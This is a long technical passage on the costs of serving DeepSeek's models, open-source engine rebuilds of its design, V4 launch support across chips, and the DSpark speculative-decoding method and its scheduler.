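The figures cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, and include the free website and app as well as the paid API. In that time V3 and R1 received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek already had the keys and values for 342 billion of the input tokens (56.3%) cached on disk. A node in prefill processed 73,700 input tokens a second, or about 32,200 excluding cached tokens. A node in decode generated 14,800 output tokens a second.

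DeepSeek used 226.75 nodes on average and 278 at the peak. It didn't report how many handled prefill and how many handled decode, but the split can be estimated from the other figures. The service took in 608 billion tokens a day, or about 7 million a second, which would occupy 95 nodes at the stated speed. It produced 1.9 million tokens a second, which would occupy 131. The sum is almost exactly the reported average, so the published numbers are at least consistent with one another. They also imply that decode used 58% of the nodes, although it handled only 22% of the tokens.

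Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. Since a decode GPU produced 1,850 tokens a second, it must have worked on about 88 answers at once. For each new token, the model attended to an average of 4,989 earlier tokens. V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, so 88 conversations of that length take up about 31 of the H800's 80 gigabytes of memory.

The service was slow by industry standards. In *DeepSeek Debrief*, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) put the usual speed at 20 to 60 tokens a second. They attributed DeepSeek's low prices largely to very large batches, which also made users wait many seconds for the first token. In their May 2025 comparison of R1 providers, Microsoft's Azure charged 2.5 times as much as DeepSeek but began to answer 25 seconds sooner.

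The tests on Huawei's chips give an idea of how much more chip time a faster service would need. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, one chip served 96 requests and produced 1,943 tokens a second. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it served only 8 requests and produced 538 tokens a second, so each token needed 3.6 times as much chip time.

### From tokens to 545%

DeepSeek estimated its costs by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

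226.75 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

For revenue, it assumed that every user paid the full price of R1, its more expensive model. The prices are in The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*, and multiplying them by the number of tokens gives nearly the same total as DeepSeek's:

| | Tokens | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
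|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027. The small difference comes from rounding in the token counts. Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, or 545% of the cost. Companies normally state profit margin as a share of revenue, which would be 84.5% here, but many news reports called the 545% figure a profit margin.

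The revenue works out to about $12.90 for each of the 43,536 GPU-hours in the calculation, compared with the assumed rent of $2. Revenue per GPU-hour is useful for comparing services of different sizes because it combines the price of tokens with the number of tokens a GPU can process.

Baptista, in *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*, noted that DeepSeek had never before disclosed anything about its margins on inference. At the claimed daily rate, revenue would be just over $200 million a year. But DeepSeek warned that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 cost much less than R1, the website and app were free, and developers received a discount at night.

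DeepSeek didn't disclose its actual revenue. It needed to collect about 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the assumed rent. That seems achievable for a company with many paying developers, but the published figures don't show whether DeepSeek collected that much.

Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) objects that far fewer people would have used the service if everyone had had to pay R1's prices. This is a good reason to doubt the $562,027 but a weaker objection to the ratio of revenue to cost, because with fewer requests DeepSeek could also have used fewer GPUs. It already did so at night, when it moved some nodes to research and training. The ratio would fall mainly if traffic became too low to fill the batches.

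The cost figure also leaves out research, development and training, as The Edge Malaysia's *China's DeepSeek says theoretical profit margin is 545% for its AI models* (2025) points out, and it excludes salaries because the formula contains only GPU rent. It counts only the nodes in use at each moment, which is reasonable for a company that has other work for its GPUs at night. A company that had to pay for all 278 peak nodes around the clock would spend $106,752 a day, and the theoretical profit margin would fall from 545% to 426%.

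You Yang, the founder of the Chinese cloud company Luchen, thought that a commercial provider would need far more spare capacity than that. Luchen had begun selling access to R1 on Huawei chips in early February, and on 1 March it announced that it would stop. According to unwire.hk (2025), You Yang argued that DeepSeek's calculation assumed that users of its app and website kept the machines fully occupied, whereas a stable API service needs another five times the computing capacity in reserve. At six times the cost, the 545% would shrink to less than 8%. After DeepSeek's supporters attacked him online, he deleted his comments and apologised.

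Five times seems high for a service as large as DeepSeek's, whose peak was only 23% above its average. A small provider with a few large customers could well have much more uneven traffic. But You had also estimated that producing 100 billion output tokens a day would take about 4,000 H800 machines. DeepSeek produced 168 billion in a day with an average of 227 machines. Either the estimate was far too pessimistic, or other companies' software was many times less efficient than DeepSeek's.

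### The SGLang rebuild

SGLang's developers tested how much of this efficiency outsiders could reproduce. Their deployment used 96 H100 GPUs in 12 nodes that Atlas Cloud provided, and dates from 5 May 2025, about two months after DeepSeek's article. Each node processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens a second.

The engineers tested the two stages separately, prefill on four nodes and decode on nine. In each test, they assumed the other stage had unlimited machines. The tests used 13 nodes in total, one more than the cluster had, so the two speeds don't describe both stages running at the same time.

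The team compared the new design with a more conventional setup that splits the model's matrices over 16 GPUs. The new design was up to 3.3 times as fast in prefill and 5.2 times as fast in decode. The team attributed the decode gain largely to batches four times as large, which fit because each GPU stored fewer weights.

SGLang's output speed looks 50% higher than DeepSeek's 14,800, and its input speed almost 30% lower than DeepSeek's 73,700. Neither comparison is fair:

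- DeepSeek's input figure includes tokens from the cache, while SGLang computed every token.
- SGLang's decode test used texts of about 2,000 tokens, compared with an average of 4,989 in DeepSeek's service, so the GPUs had less cache to read and could serve more requests at once.
- SGLang's users would have received a token about every 100 milliseconds, only half the speed that DeepSeek's users got.
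- DeepSeek averaged its figures over a day of real traffic, while SGLang kept its machines full.
- The H100's NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 400 on the H800, according to Zhao and colleagues.

DeepSeek had also published recordings of its GPUs running under fixed conditions, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and 128 requests per GPU in decode. SGLang's developers ran further tests to match those conditions for a closer comparison.

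| | Prefill: input tokens a second per node | Decode: output tokens a second per node |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, live service | 32,206 (without cached tokens) | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek, recordings | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang, as built | 50,302 | 22,282 (shorter texts, 256 requests per GPU) |
| SGLang, partly simulated | 59,337 | 17,373 |

The last row is 5% to 7% below DeepSeek's recordings, but the team had to simulate part of the system to get this result. For prefill, it chose experts at random to imitate perfect load balancing. Without this, SGLang was 20% slower than DeepSeek. For decode, it simulated multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which V3 predicts an additional token at each step. SGLang couldn't yet combine this efficiently with the rest of the design, so the team added dummy calculations to take up the extra time and assumed that 70% of the predictions would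 be correct.

The table also shows why cost estimates based on benchmarks can be too low. In prefill, DeepSeek's live service ran at only about half the speed of its own recordings. The SGLang Team estimated that its deployment could produce a million output tokens for $0.20, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model. That figure matches the deployment's decode speed at $2 per GPU-hour, so it leaves out the cost of prefill and idle machines. The same calculation for DeepSeek's live service gives $0.30.

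### Building from a description

Besides DeepSeek's article, SGLang's developers used DeepEP, DeepGEMM and EPLB, which provided code for some of the most difficult operations. They could also compare their timings with those in the recordings. For example, their expert kernels were 25% slower than DeepSeek's in decode, possibly because they had spread the experts over half as many nodes.

The article gave them a design that would have been hard to find by trial and error, including separate stages and overlapping half-batches, but they still had to write much of the engine. To separate prefill and decode, they built a system in which a decode server reserves memory for each new request and a prefill server sends the finished cache there in the background.

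The half-batches caused a problem that DeepSeek's diagrams didn't cover. During prefill, the CPU has to wait for DeepEP's count of incoming tokens, and the GPU can run out of work in the meantime. The engineers solved this by submitting the next computation before starting the transfer. Their acknowledgements name dozens of people, including staff at Nvidia and LinkedIn, so the rebuild is evidence of what a large, expert group can do with a good description and the main libraries. A small company would probably have had to wait for SGLang's code.

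The Huawei system better tests how useful the description was without DeepSeek's code, because Huawei's engineers had to write kernels for a different kind of chip. The paper describes DeepSeek's deployment as a valuable reference. In prefill, the engineers kept the division into 32 parts, each with ten experts including the shared one. In decode, they went further than DeepSeek and spread the experts over 320 processors on 160 chips. Each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second at 49.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 1,850 at about 50 milliseconds for each H800 in DeepSeek's live service. Huawei's test, like SGLang's, was run under controlled conditions, and it assumed that 70% of the extra guesses were right. Even so, the result indicates that much of the design's value didn't depend on Nvidia's chips or DeepSeek's kernels.

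Other engineers soon adapted the approach to more hardware. In June 2025 SGLang reached 7,583 output tokens a second per GPU on Nvidia's GB200 system, 2.7 times its H100 result, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025). By September the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group was using SGLang to serve R1 on the H20, a much weaker chip. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 16,500 input and 5,700 output tokens a second per node. SGLang's main competitor, vLLM, also adopted large-scale expert parallelism and reached a reported 2,200 tokens a second per H200.

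Live traffic remained the hardest part to reproduce. In SGLang's May 2025 tests, users would have waited two to five seconds for the first token, and 96 GPUs weren't enough for long texts. The team also hadn't tested shifts in demand for experts during the day. SGLang's developers were still improving this part of the system in June 2026, when LMSYS reported that dividing tokens better among copies of the same expert raised total throughput by 0.84% to 7.34%.

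## Why DeepSeek held back its engine in April 2025

SGLang's developers had to rebuild DeepSeek's engine from a description because DeepSeek had kept the engine private. DeepSeek gave its reasons in April 2025 in a short statement, *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*. Despite the title, DeepSeek wrote that it would share only parts of the engine, because it had considered publishing all of it and had run into three obstacles.

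### Three obstacles

The engine began as a fork of vLLM, meaning that DeepSeek copied the project's code and developed it separately. Open-source licences allow this, and it is a quick way to get a working engine. DeepSeek made its copy more than a year before April 2025. vLLM's public repository dates from February 2023, according to the software index ecosyste.ms, so the project was at most about 14 months old when DeepSeek copied it.

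A fork becomes harder to maintain as the two versions drift apart. When vLLM's developers fix a fault in their scheduler, DeepSeek's engineers can copy the fix in minutes if they have left that part alone. If they have rewritten it, they must work out whether their own version has the same fault and then write a different fix. DeepSeek's improvements are just as hard to move into vLLM. vLLM also changes quickly, and its *Release v0.28.0* contains 584 changes from 270 contributors. DeepSeek had built on the design of vLLM's original engine, V0, which vLLM's developers had deprecated in favour of a redesigned one by August 2025 (Gordić, *Inside vLLM*, 2025).

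DeepSeek had also heavily customised its copy for its own models, which made the code hard to extend to other uses. For example, an engine that only runs models with multi-head latent attention can leave out the code for other kinds of attention. Anyone who wanted to run Llama on it would have to put that code back.

Another obstacle was the engine's dependence on DeepSeek's internal infrastructure, including its cluster management tools. Such tools assign machines to jobs, start programs on them and replace machines that fail. DeepSeek needs a lot of this coordination because one decode unit for V3 spans 144 GPUs and some nodes switch to research at night. If an engine gets its list of machines from a private tool, it won't start in a data centre that uses a different one. DeepSeek could have published the tools and their dependencies, or rewritten the engine to work with common alternatives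 and tested it on clusters unlike its own.

The last obstacle was maintenance. DeepSeek described itself as a small research team that lacked the capacity to maintain a large open-source project. The open-source engine vLLM, for example, had 2,988 open issues in October 2025, such as bug reports and requests. An engineer who spent 20 minutes on each would need about six months of full-time work to go through them once. The teams behind vLLM and SGLang have since founded companies, Inferact and RadixArk, and each has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to develop its engine, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis.

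All three obstacles are good reasons to think that few outsiders could have run the engine, but weaker reasons for not letting them read it. DeepSeek could have posted the code once, with a warning that it wouldn't answer questions. vLLM's and SGLang's developers could then have studied the request balancers, which the March article described without including code, but so could DeepSeek's competitors.

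DeepSeek was also partly responsible for the obstacles. One commenter in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* had heard similar explanations from other groups, and argued that developers who work in private and publish only at the end will always struggle to make their code useful to others. The commenter still saw DeepSeek's willingness to reconcile its version with the public one as a good sign.

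### Sharing parts and preparing launches

DeepSeek chose to work with existing projects instead. It would turn reusable parts of the engine into independent libraries, as it had done in February, and share design improvements and their implementation details.

Contributing code to existing engines shifts most of the upkeep to the people who already maintain them. When vLLM's developers change their engine, they also adapt DeepSeek's contributions and test them on chips that DeepSeek doesn't use. But some parts of an engine are hard to separate from the rest. For example, a matrix multiplication kernel needs only two tables of numbers and returns a third, but a load balancer has to track the work on every GPU and be able to move it between them, so its code interacts with nearly every other part of the engine.

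In a note at the end of the statement, DeepSeek promised to coordinate its inference work with open-source developers and hardware makers before each future model launch, so that the community could have "state-of-the-art (SOTA) support from Day-0". Early support matters because the weights of a model with a new architecture are of little use until some engine can run them, and until then customers can only buy access to the model from its developer. The promise set a high standard, since an engine can run a model on the first day and still be far from state-of-the-art speed.

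### A difficult model to support

V4, which DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026, was a hard test because its attention works differently from that of earlier models. Each layer keeps full cache entries for only the 128 most recent tokens. Most layers also keep a compressed record of the earlier text. Some of these store one entry for every 4 tokens and use only the 512 most relevant entries, while others store one for every 128 tokens and use them all. vLLM calculated that a conversation of about a million tokens needs 9.62 gibibytes of cache at 16-bit precision, compared with 83.9 for a model of the same depth with V3.2's design.

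This saves memory but complicates the engine, which now has to manage several caches that grow at different rates. vLLM's developers dealt with this by always reserving space in blocks of 256 tokens. A block holds 64 entries in one kind of layer and 2 in the other, but the scheduler can count blocks the same way for both.

Unfinished groups are another problem. After 300 tokens, a layer that compresses 128 tokens at a time has two complete entries and 44 tokens towards the next. If a decode machine takes over the conversation then, it needs the partial result too. vLLM's developers stored these partial results as if they were another short window of recent tokens, so their existing code for reusing and transferring caches could handle them.

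SGLang's developers instead kept one index of token positions, with a separate link from each position to each cache. The engine can then delete the full entries for old tokens while keeping the compressed ones, which later requests with the same opening can reuse.

Both engines could run V4 when it came out. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* thanks DeepSeek for its "Day-0 collaboration", and given the amount of new code, the developers had very likely seen the design in advance. SGLang's partner project Miles could also train V4 further with reinforcement learning, which went beyond what DeepSeek had promised. NVIDIA pointed its customers to launch-day settings for both engines, including some that ran prefill and decode separately on more than 100 GPUs.

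LMSYS measured how fast SGLang could generate text for a single user. Running V4-Pro on Nvidia's B200 chips, it produced 199 tokens a second with 4,000 tokens of context and 180 with 900,000. Running V4-Flash on the older H200, it produced 266 and 240, which was faster because V4-Flash is a smaller model. Speed fell by only about 10% in both cases, which is good evidence that SGLang's developers had the new attention working properly. The test didn't measure the cost of serving thousands of users.

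LMSYS had more trouble when it tested another open-source engine, which it didn't name. Prompts of more than 200,000 tokens didn't finish within LMSYS's time limit. With multi-token prediction, V4-Pro gained only about 1.19 accepted tokens per step, compared with about 2.5 in SGLang. LMSYS warned that it might have missed some settings, and it had an obvious interest in the result. Still, vLLM called its own support an "initial release" and had yet to add DeepSeek's combined kernel for experts and communication, which SGLang already used.

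### Day 0 to day 43

SemiAnalysis's measurements are a better test because it had no engine of its own to promote. Its InferenceX project runs the same model on many combinations of chip and engine and repeats the tests as the software changes. Anyone can download the settings it uses. Shan and colleagues followed V4-Pro from its release to 6 June, day 43.

Shan and colleagues found that most of the recommended settings for vLLM and SGLang ran on Nvidia's newer chips without major problems from the start. vLLM could also run prefill and decode separately on the GB200, a system that links 72 GPUs. At low speeds per user, this gave up to five times the throughput of the B200, although the settings were still rudimentary.

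V4 initially ran much worse on AMD's chips. LMSYS had listed AMD among the supported hardware, but the only working settings SemiAnalysis could find for the MI355X gave each user 1 or 2 tokens a second, slower than most people read. V4's experts use 4-bit weights, which didn't work on the chip at first, so the testers had to use an 8-bit version. Many operations also lacked fast kernels and fell back on generic PyTorch code. AMD's engineers replaced these fallbacks one by one, and by day 26 throughput had risen more than a hundredfold. Anyone who had bought AMD chips to serve V4 therefore waited about a month for usable software. In June, neither vLLM nor SGLang could yet spread V4-Pro over several AMD machines.

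V4-Pro represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, but one kernel in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own engine, had a fixed length of 4,096, which is correct for V4-Flash. At first an error check stopped the program. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without adding support for the longer lists, so for more than a week the engine produced invalid text under its default settings. SemiAnalysis's engineers traced the fault and wrote the fix. This illustrates DeepSeek's 2025 point about customised code, because an assumption that holds for one model can go unnoticed in a kernel until someone tries another model.

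Huawei also supported V4 on the first day, and DeepSeek served part of its own API traffic on Huawei chips from the start. When V3 and R1 came out, only Nvidia's software was ready immediately.

The engines that worked immediately also became much faster over the following weeks:

| Chip and engine | At launch | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300, SGLang | About 2,200 tokens a second per GPU, at about 50 per user | About 11,200 in June, with multi-token prediction | PyTorch |
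| Nvidia B200, vLLM | 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt, at 50 per user | Nearly 500,000 by 5 June | Shan and colleagues |
| AMD MI355X, SGLang | 1 to 2 tokens a second per user | More than 100 times the throughput by day 26 | Shan and colleagues |
| AMD MI355X, ATOM (AMD's own engine) | One request at a time | Up to 512 at a time | Shan and colleagues |
| Nvidia, TensorRT-LLM | No working support for V4-Pro | Faster than the other engines with large batches by June | Shan and colleagues |

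The headline fivefold gain in PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* overstates how much the engine itself improved, because it compares SGLang without multi-token prediction at launch to SGLang with it in June. Without multi-token prediction in either case, throughput at 40 tokens a second per user rose 2.1 times. With it, throughput at 80 tokens a second rose 2.6 times.

It is unclear whether users could have had multi-token prediction from the start. LMSYS and PyTorch list it among SGLang's launch features, but Shan and colleagues say support began on day 3. The code may have existed before any settings worked in SemiAnalysis's tests.

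Some of the improvement came from finding better settings. At launch, most of the GB300 tests spread the experts over 8 GPUs and used one or two groups of machines for prefill. By 20 May the engineers were using 16 GPUs and 4 to 12 prefill groups. In March 2025 DeepSeek had explained why spreading experts widely helps, but the best numbers depend on the model and the chip, and outsiders had to find them by testing.

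Other gains came from correcting mistakes. SGLang had set aside too much memory for the window of recent tokens when a decode machine accepted a request, because it didn't properly separate the length of the whole text from the 128 tokens the window needs. The prompts in these tests were 8,192 tokens long, 64 times the length of the window. Fixing this left room for more requests at once. Another fix, a single line that corrected the scaling of some 8-bit numbers, raised the share of predicted tokens that V4-Pro accepted from 57% to 70% in one run.

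By June, according to Shan and colleagues, the GB300 could produce a million output tokens for about 16 cents at 50 tokens a second per user. At launch, the same chips had a fifth of the throughput, so a million tokens would have cost about 80 cents. A company selling access to V4 could therefore offer it on the first day, but at a much higher cost than six weeks later.

DeepSeek largely kept its promise that others could run the model from day 0, at least on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, but the speed was not yet state of the art. On the GB300, the launch software reached less than half of the achievable throughput, even in the like-for-like comparison. DeepSeek can't be blamed for all of this, since it doesn't write AMD's kernels or choose SGLang's settings. But early access to a design clearly doesn't give others the performance of an engine that its developers have already tuned.

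### What had changed by October 2026

On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek published an engine after all. *DeepInfer* acknowledges that DeepSeek first built the engine mainly on vLLM and also took ideas from SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. When vLLM's developers had earlier announced support for V4, they thanked DeepSeek for publishing the model and DeepSeek's leadership for "their trust and support in vLLM".

DeepSeek avoided the problem of customised code by keeping the engine specialised. DeepInfer runs only V4.1-Flash, and only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950. Riley reports that it does not support the older Hopper chips, which include the H800s on which DeepSeek built its reputation for efficiency. Supporting one model on two kinds of chip takes far less work than maintaining vLLM.

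DeepSeek has nevertheless taken on some of the upkeep it declined in 2025. According to Global Times, it promised to keep publishing inference code for its future models, and later performance improvements, in DeepInfer. If it publishes each model's code on launch day, outside developers will be able to compare their own engines with a working, tuned example, which they couldn't do for V4.

DeepSeek has withheld the code for cache management and load balancing because it is tightly coupled to the company's own systems, much the same reason as in April 2025. This time DeepSeek has explained how both work, in a question-and-answer document and a post on the Chinese website Zhihu, but outsiders still have to write the code for their own clusters.

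## DSpark and speculative decoding

In April 2025 DeepSeek promised to release reusable parts of its engine separately. One of them is DSpark, its method of speculative decoding. DeepSeek developed it with Peking University and released it on 27 June 2026, according to TMTPost's *北大与DeepSeek联合开源DSpark框架，高并发下生成速度提升超60%*. By then it had been running on the live V4 service for about seven weeks.

### Guessing and checking

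Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic circuits that are mostly idle during decode. A small model, the drafter, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the large model has to generate its own tokens one at a time. When it checks the drafter's tokens, the earlier guesses fill in the missing text, so it can process them in parallel, much as it does a prompt in prefill.

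Suppose an answer so far reads "The capital of France is", and the drafter guesses "Paris", "and", "it", "lies". The large model processes all four guesses at once and calculates the probability of each possible token at each position. The engine then checks the guesses from left to right. If "Paris" and "and" pass but "it" fails, the engine discards "it" and "lies", and the large model supplies its own token in place of "it", so the round produces three tokens. If all four guesses pass, the large model adds a fifth token, since it has already calculated the probabilities for the next position. Even if the first guess fails, the round produces one token, because the large model replaces that guess.

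The engine accepts a guess with probability

min(1, *p*<sub>target</sub> / *p*<sub>draft</sub>)

where *p*<sub>target</sub> is the probability that the large model gives the token and *p*<sub>draft</sub> the probability that the drafter gave it. After a rejection, it draws the replacement from the tokens that the drafter had made too unlikely, in proportion to the shortfall.

This rule leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. In an example adapted from Cheng and colleagues, the next token can only be A or B. The large model chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, while the drafter chooses each 50% of the time. The engine accepts every drafted A, which accounts for 50% of all cases. It accepts a drafted B with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%, which accounts for another 30%. In the remaining 20%, it rejects B and outputs A, the only token whose probability the drafter had set too low.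 Overall, A appears 70% of the time and B 30%, the same as with the large model alone.

The same holds for any number of tokens. A token comes out as an accepted guess with probability min(*p*<sub>draft</sub>, *p*<sub>target</sub>) and as a replacement with probability max(0, *p*<sub>target</sub> − *p*<sub>draft</sub>), and these probabilities add up to *p*<sub>target</sub>. A bad drafter therefore can't make the answers worse, though it can slow the service down.

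The average time per token is

(drafting time + checking time) / tokens produced per round

Suppose an ordinary decode step takes 20 milliseconds, drafting takes 2 and checking takes 21, so a round of drafting and checking takes 23. If a round produces 3.3 tokens on average, each token takes about 7 milliseconds. If the large model rejects every first guess, each token takes 23 milliseconds, which is slower than ordinary decoding. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) reports 383.7 tokens a second for a single user of V4-Pro on eight Nvidia B300 chips, with about five tokens per round, so each round must have taken about 13 milliseconds.

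### Linking the guesses

Some drafters, such as Eagle3, generate guesses one at a time. Each guess depends on the previous ones, but drafting time grows with the number of guesses, so the network has to be small. DFlash fills in all positions in one pass, so it can use a larger network, but it chooses each token independently of the others.

Suppose the answer is equally likely to continue with "of course" or "no problem". DFlash would select "of" or "no" with equal probability for the first position, and independently select "course" or "problem" for the second. Half of its drafts would then read "of problem" or "no course", and the large model would almost certainly reject the second word.

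DSpark adds a small sequential step to DFlash's design. The main network scores every possible token for every position in one pass. A second component, the Markov head, then picks tokens from left to right, adjusting the scores for each position based on the token before it. For example, after "of", it raises the score of "course" and lowers the score of "problem".

A table with an adjustment for every pair of tokens would need about 10 billion entries for a vocabulary of 100,000. DeepSeek approximates it with two tables that each hold 256 numbers per token, about 51 million in total. The sequential step, which looks up these numbers, lengthened a whole round by only 0.2% to 1.3% with 128 requests in a batch. The researchers also tried a head that takes all earlier guesses in the draft into account, but it improved the results only slightly, so they kept the simpler one.

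To compare the three drafters, Cheng and colleagues trained them on the same 1.3 million samples and had each make seven guesses per round. With Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as the large model, the average number of tokens per round, including the one that the large model supplies, was:

| Task | Eagle3 | DFlash | DSpark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.56 | 4.80 | 5.57 |
| Code | 3.87 | 4.44 | 5.12 |
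| Chat | 2.40 | 2.95 | 3.49 |

Across Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, DSpark produced 27% to 31% more tokens per round than Eagle3 and 16% to 18% more than DFlash. On Google's Gemma4-12B, its lead over DFlash was similar, but its lead over Eagle3 was only about 7%, so its advantage over a good sequential drafter depends a lot on the model.

DFlash beat Eagle3 on Qwen3 despite its incoherent drafts because its first guesses were accepted more often. The first guess matters most, since rejecting it discards the whole draft. In chat, Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of DFlash's first guesses but only 53% of Eagle3's, because DFlash had five layers and Eagle3 one. Further into the draft, when all earlier guesses had passed, the model accepted up to 74% of Eagle3's next guesses, while DFlash's rate fell to 63%. DSpark combines a strong first guess with coherent later ones, and even a two-layer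 version beat the five-layer DFlash.

These tests measured tokens per round, not speed, and the large model always checked all seven guessed tokens. In chat, it rejected more than half of them.

### Choosing what to check

A rejected guess has almost no effect on an idle chip, but on a busy one it takes up batch space that another user's tokens could have used. DSpark therefore drafts a full block every time but checks only part of it when the machine is busy.

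The confidence head, another small component of the drafter, estimates for each guess the probability that it will pass if all the earlier ones do. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that a guess survives. With confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the results are:

| Guess | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of survival | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
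| Expected tokens if checking stops here | 1.90 | 2.62 | 3.05 | 3.22 | 3.26 |

The last two checks add only about 0.2 expected tokens, or 7%, so they are worthwhile only if they make the round less than 7% longer. For a single user, they almost certainly are worthwhile. But if 200 users have drafts like this one, the two checks increase the batch from 800 tokens to 1,200. If the step then takes 50 milliseconds instead of 40, total output falls from about 15,300 tokens a second to 13,000.

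The scheduler makes this calculation for the whole batch. When the engine starts, it measures how many steps a second it can run at each batch size. During service, the scheduler ranks all users' guesses by their chance of survival and looks for the cut-off that gives the highest

expected tokens per step × steps per second

The fifth guess in predictable code can rank above the first guess in a poem. Within one draft, a guess's chance of survival never exceeds that of the guess before it, so the scheduler never selects a guess without also selecting all earlier ones.

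This calculation needs accurate probabilities, but the confidence head was overconfident, with average errors of 3% to 8%. DeepSeek corrects the head's estimates one position at a time, using data held out from training, which reduces the error to about 1%.

A poorly designed scheduler could also change the model's answers. In the example with A and B, suppose the drafter is confident about what follows A but not about what follows B. A scheduler that uses the whole draft to decide what to check might check drafts that begin with A and skip those that begin with B. Half of the drafts begin with A, and the engine outputs A for all of them. For the other half, the large model chooses without using the draft and picks A 70% of the time. A then appears 85% of the time instead of 70%.

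To avoid this bias, the system must decide whether to check a guess without using that guess or later ones in the same draft. In production, DeepSeek sets the total number of checks using confidences from two steps earlier, which also lets the engine prepare a step before the current one's token count is known. It then assigns those checks to the highest-ranked current guesses. A later guess can't displace an earlier one from the same draft, because it never has a higher chance of being accepted.

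### Live traffic and the October figures

Before DSpark, DeepSeek used multi-token prediction with one guessed token per round (MTP-1) for V4. It avoided longer drafts because always checking three or five guesses reduced total throughput when many people were using the service. DSpark guesses up to five tokens per round. With DSpark, the engine processed four to six tokens per request in each step at moderate load, including the token before the draft, and fewer as load increased. Under MTP-1, it always processed two.

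At the same total throughput, V4-Flash users received text 60% to 85% faster with DSpark than with MTP-1, and V4-Pro users received it 57% to 78% faster. DeepSeek can also use the improvement to serve more people at a fixed speed. With a minimum of 80 tokens a second for each V4-Flash user, DSpark raised total throughput by 51%. With a minimum of 35 tokens a second for each V4-Pro user, the gain was 52%.

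At a required speed of 120 tokens a second on V4-Flash, the throughput gain was 661%. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating this as a typical speed-up, because MTP-1 could serve only a few users at once at that speed. The result mainly means that DeepSeek could now offer a speed that was previously impractical.

The figures come from real traffic, so they are more relevant to DeepSeek's costs than benchmark results would be. But DeepSeek replaced the drafter, lengthened the drafts and added the scheduler at once, so the comparison with MTP-1 doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

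Figures published with DeepInfer in October 2026 show the scheduler's contribution more clearly. DSpark still drafted five tokens at a time, and selective checking cut the number of guesses checked by about 30%, according to Riley. DeepSeek estimated that this raised throughput by 4% to 7% at its production load. The baseline appears to be the same drafter with all five guesses checked every time. If so, DeepSeek now checks about 3.5 of the five on average.

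The October gain is much smaller mainly because the baseline already includes the new drafter and the longer drafts. In the example with confidences from 0.9 down to 0.2, checking one guess gives 1.9 tokens per round and checking all five gives 3.26, or 72% more. If rounds took equally long, the extra tokens alone would produce a speed-up similar to the one DeepSeek measured against MTP-1. The scheduler mostly affects the last few guesses, which add few tokens and take little extra time to check on a machine with spare capacity. DeepSeek's machines often have spare capacity. In the V4 service, memory for KV caches and the number of waiting requests often kept batches well below the size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

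The two figures also measure different things, speed per user in June and total throughput in October. Even so, most of DSpark's benefit at normal load probably comes from better and longer drafts. The scheduler matters more at busy times, when always checking five guesses would use compute that other requests need. A gain of 4% to 7% could still let a company with 10,000 GPUs serve the same traffic with roughly 400 to 650 fewer.

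DSpark drafts the full block even for a difficult question where the large model rejects most guesses, and selective checking can't recover the time spent drafting. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a future drafter could stop early in such cases.

### Tests by other developers

Tests in SGLang and vLLM support this account of where the gains come from. LMSYS ran V4-Flash on H200 chips with 1 to 256 simultaneous requests. DSpark gave a clearly better combination of speed and throughput than both multi-token prediction and ordinary decoding. With one request, variable-length checking was no faster than checking the whole draft. It became faster as the number of requests grew, and the advantage was larger for text that was harder to predict.

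In another test, LMSYS mixed school mathematics problems, general chat questions and requests for poetry. The scheduler used an average window of 5.24 tokens for mathematics, 3.78 for chat and 2.91 for poetry, out of a maximum of six. To measure how many acceptable tokens the scheduler left out, the engineers also ran a version that checked every guess but kept only those the scheduler had selected. The selected guesses contained 88% to 97% of the tokens that a full check would have accepted. The engineers described their scheduler as a first version that still needed tuning.

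In August 2026 vLLM (2026) added the same feature and tested it on an updated V4-Pro with seven guesses. More than 70% of first guesses were accepted, compared with fewer than 10% of seventh guesses. With few users, variable checking performed like a long fixed draft, and with many users it performed like a short one. None of the fixed lengths tested offered a better combination of speed and throughput at any load up to 256 simultaneous requests. Operators therefore don't have to choose one fixed length for both quiet and busy hours.

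vLLM's tests also revealed a complication. The engine has prerecorded kernel sequences only for certain batch sizes, so it rounds each batch up to the next one. A batch of 121 tokens takes about as long as one of 128, so the scheduler can check seven more guesses almost for free. At launch the feature worked only on recent Blackwell chips, and it didn't support some common options, such as splitting a model's layers into a pipeline.

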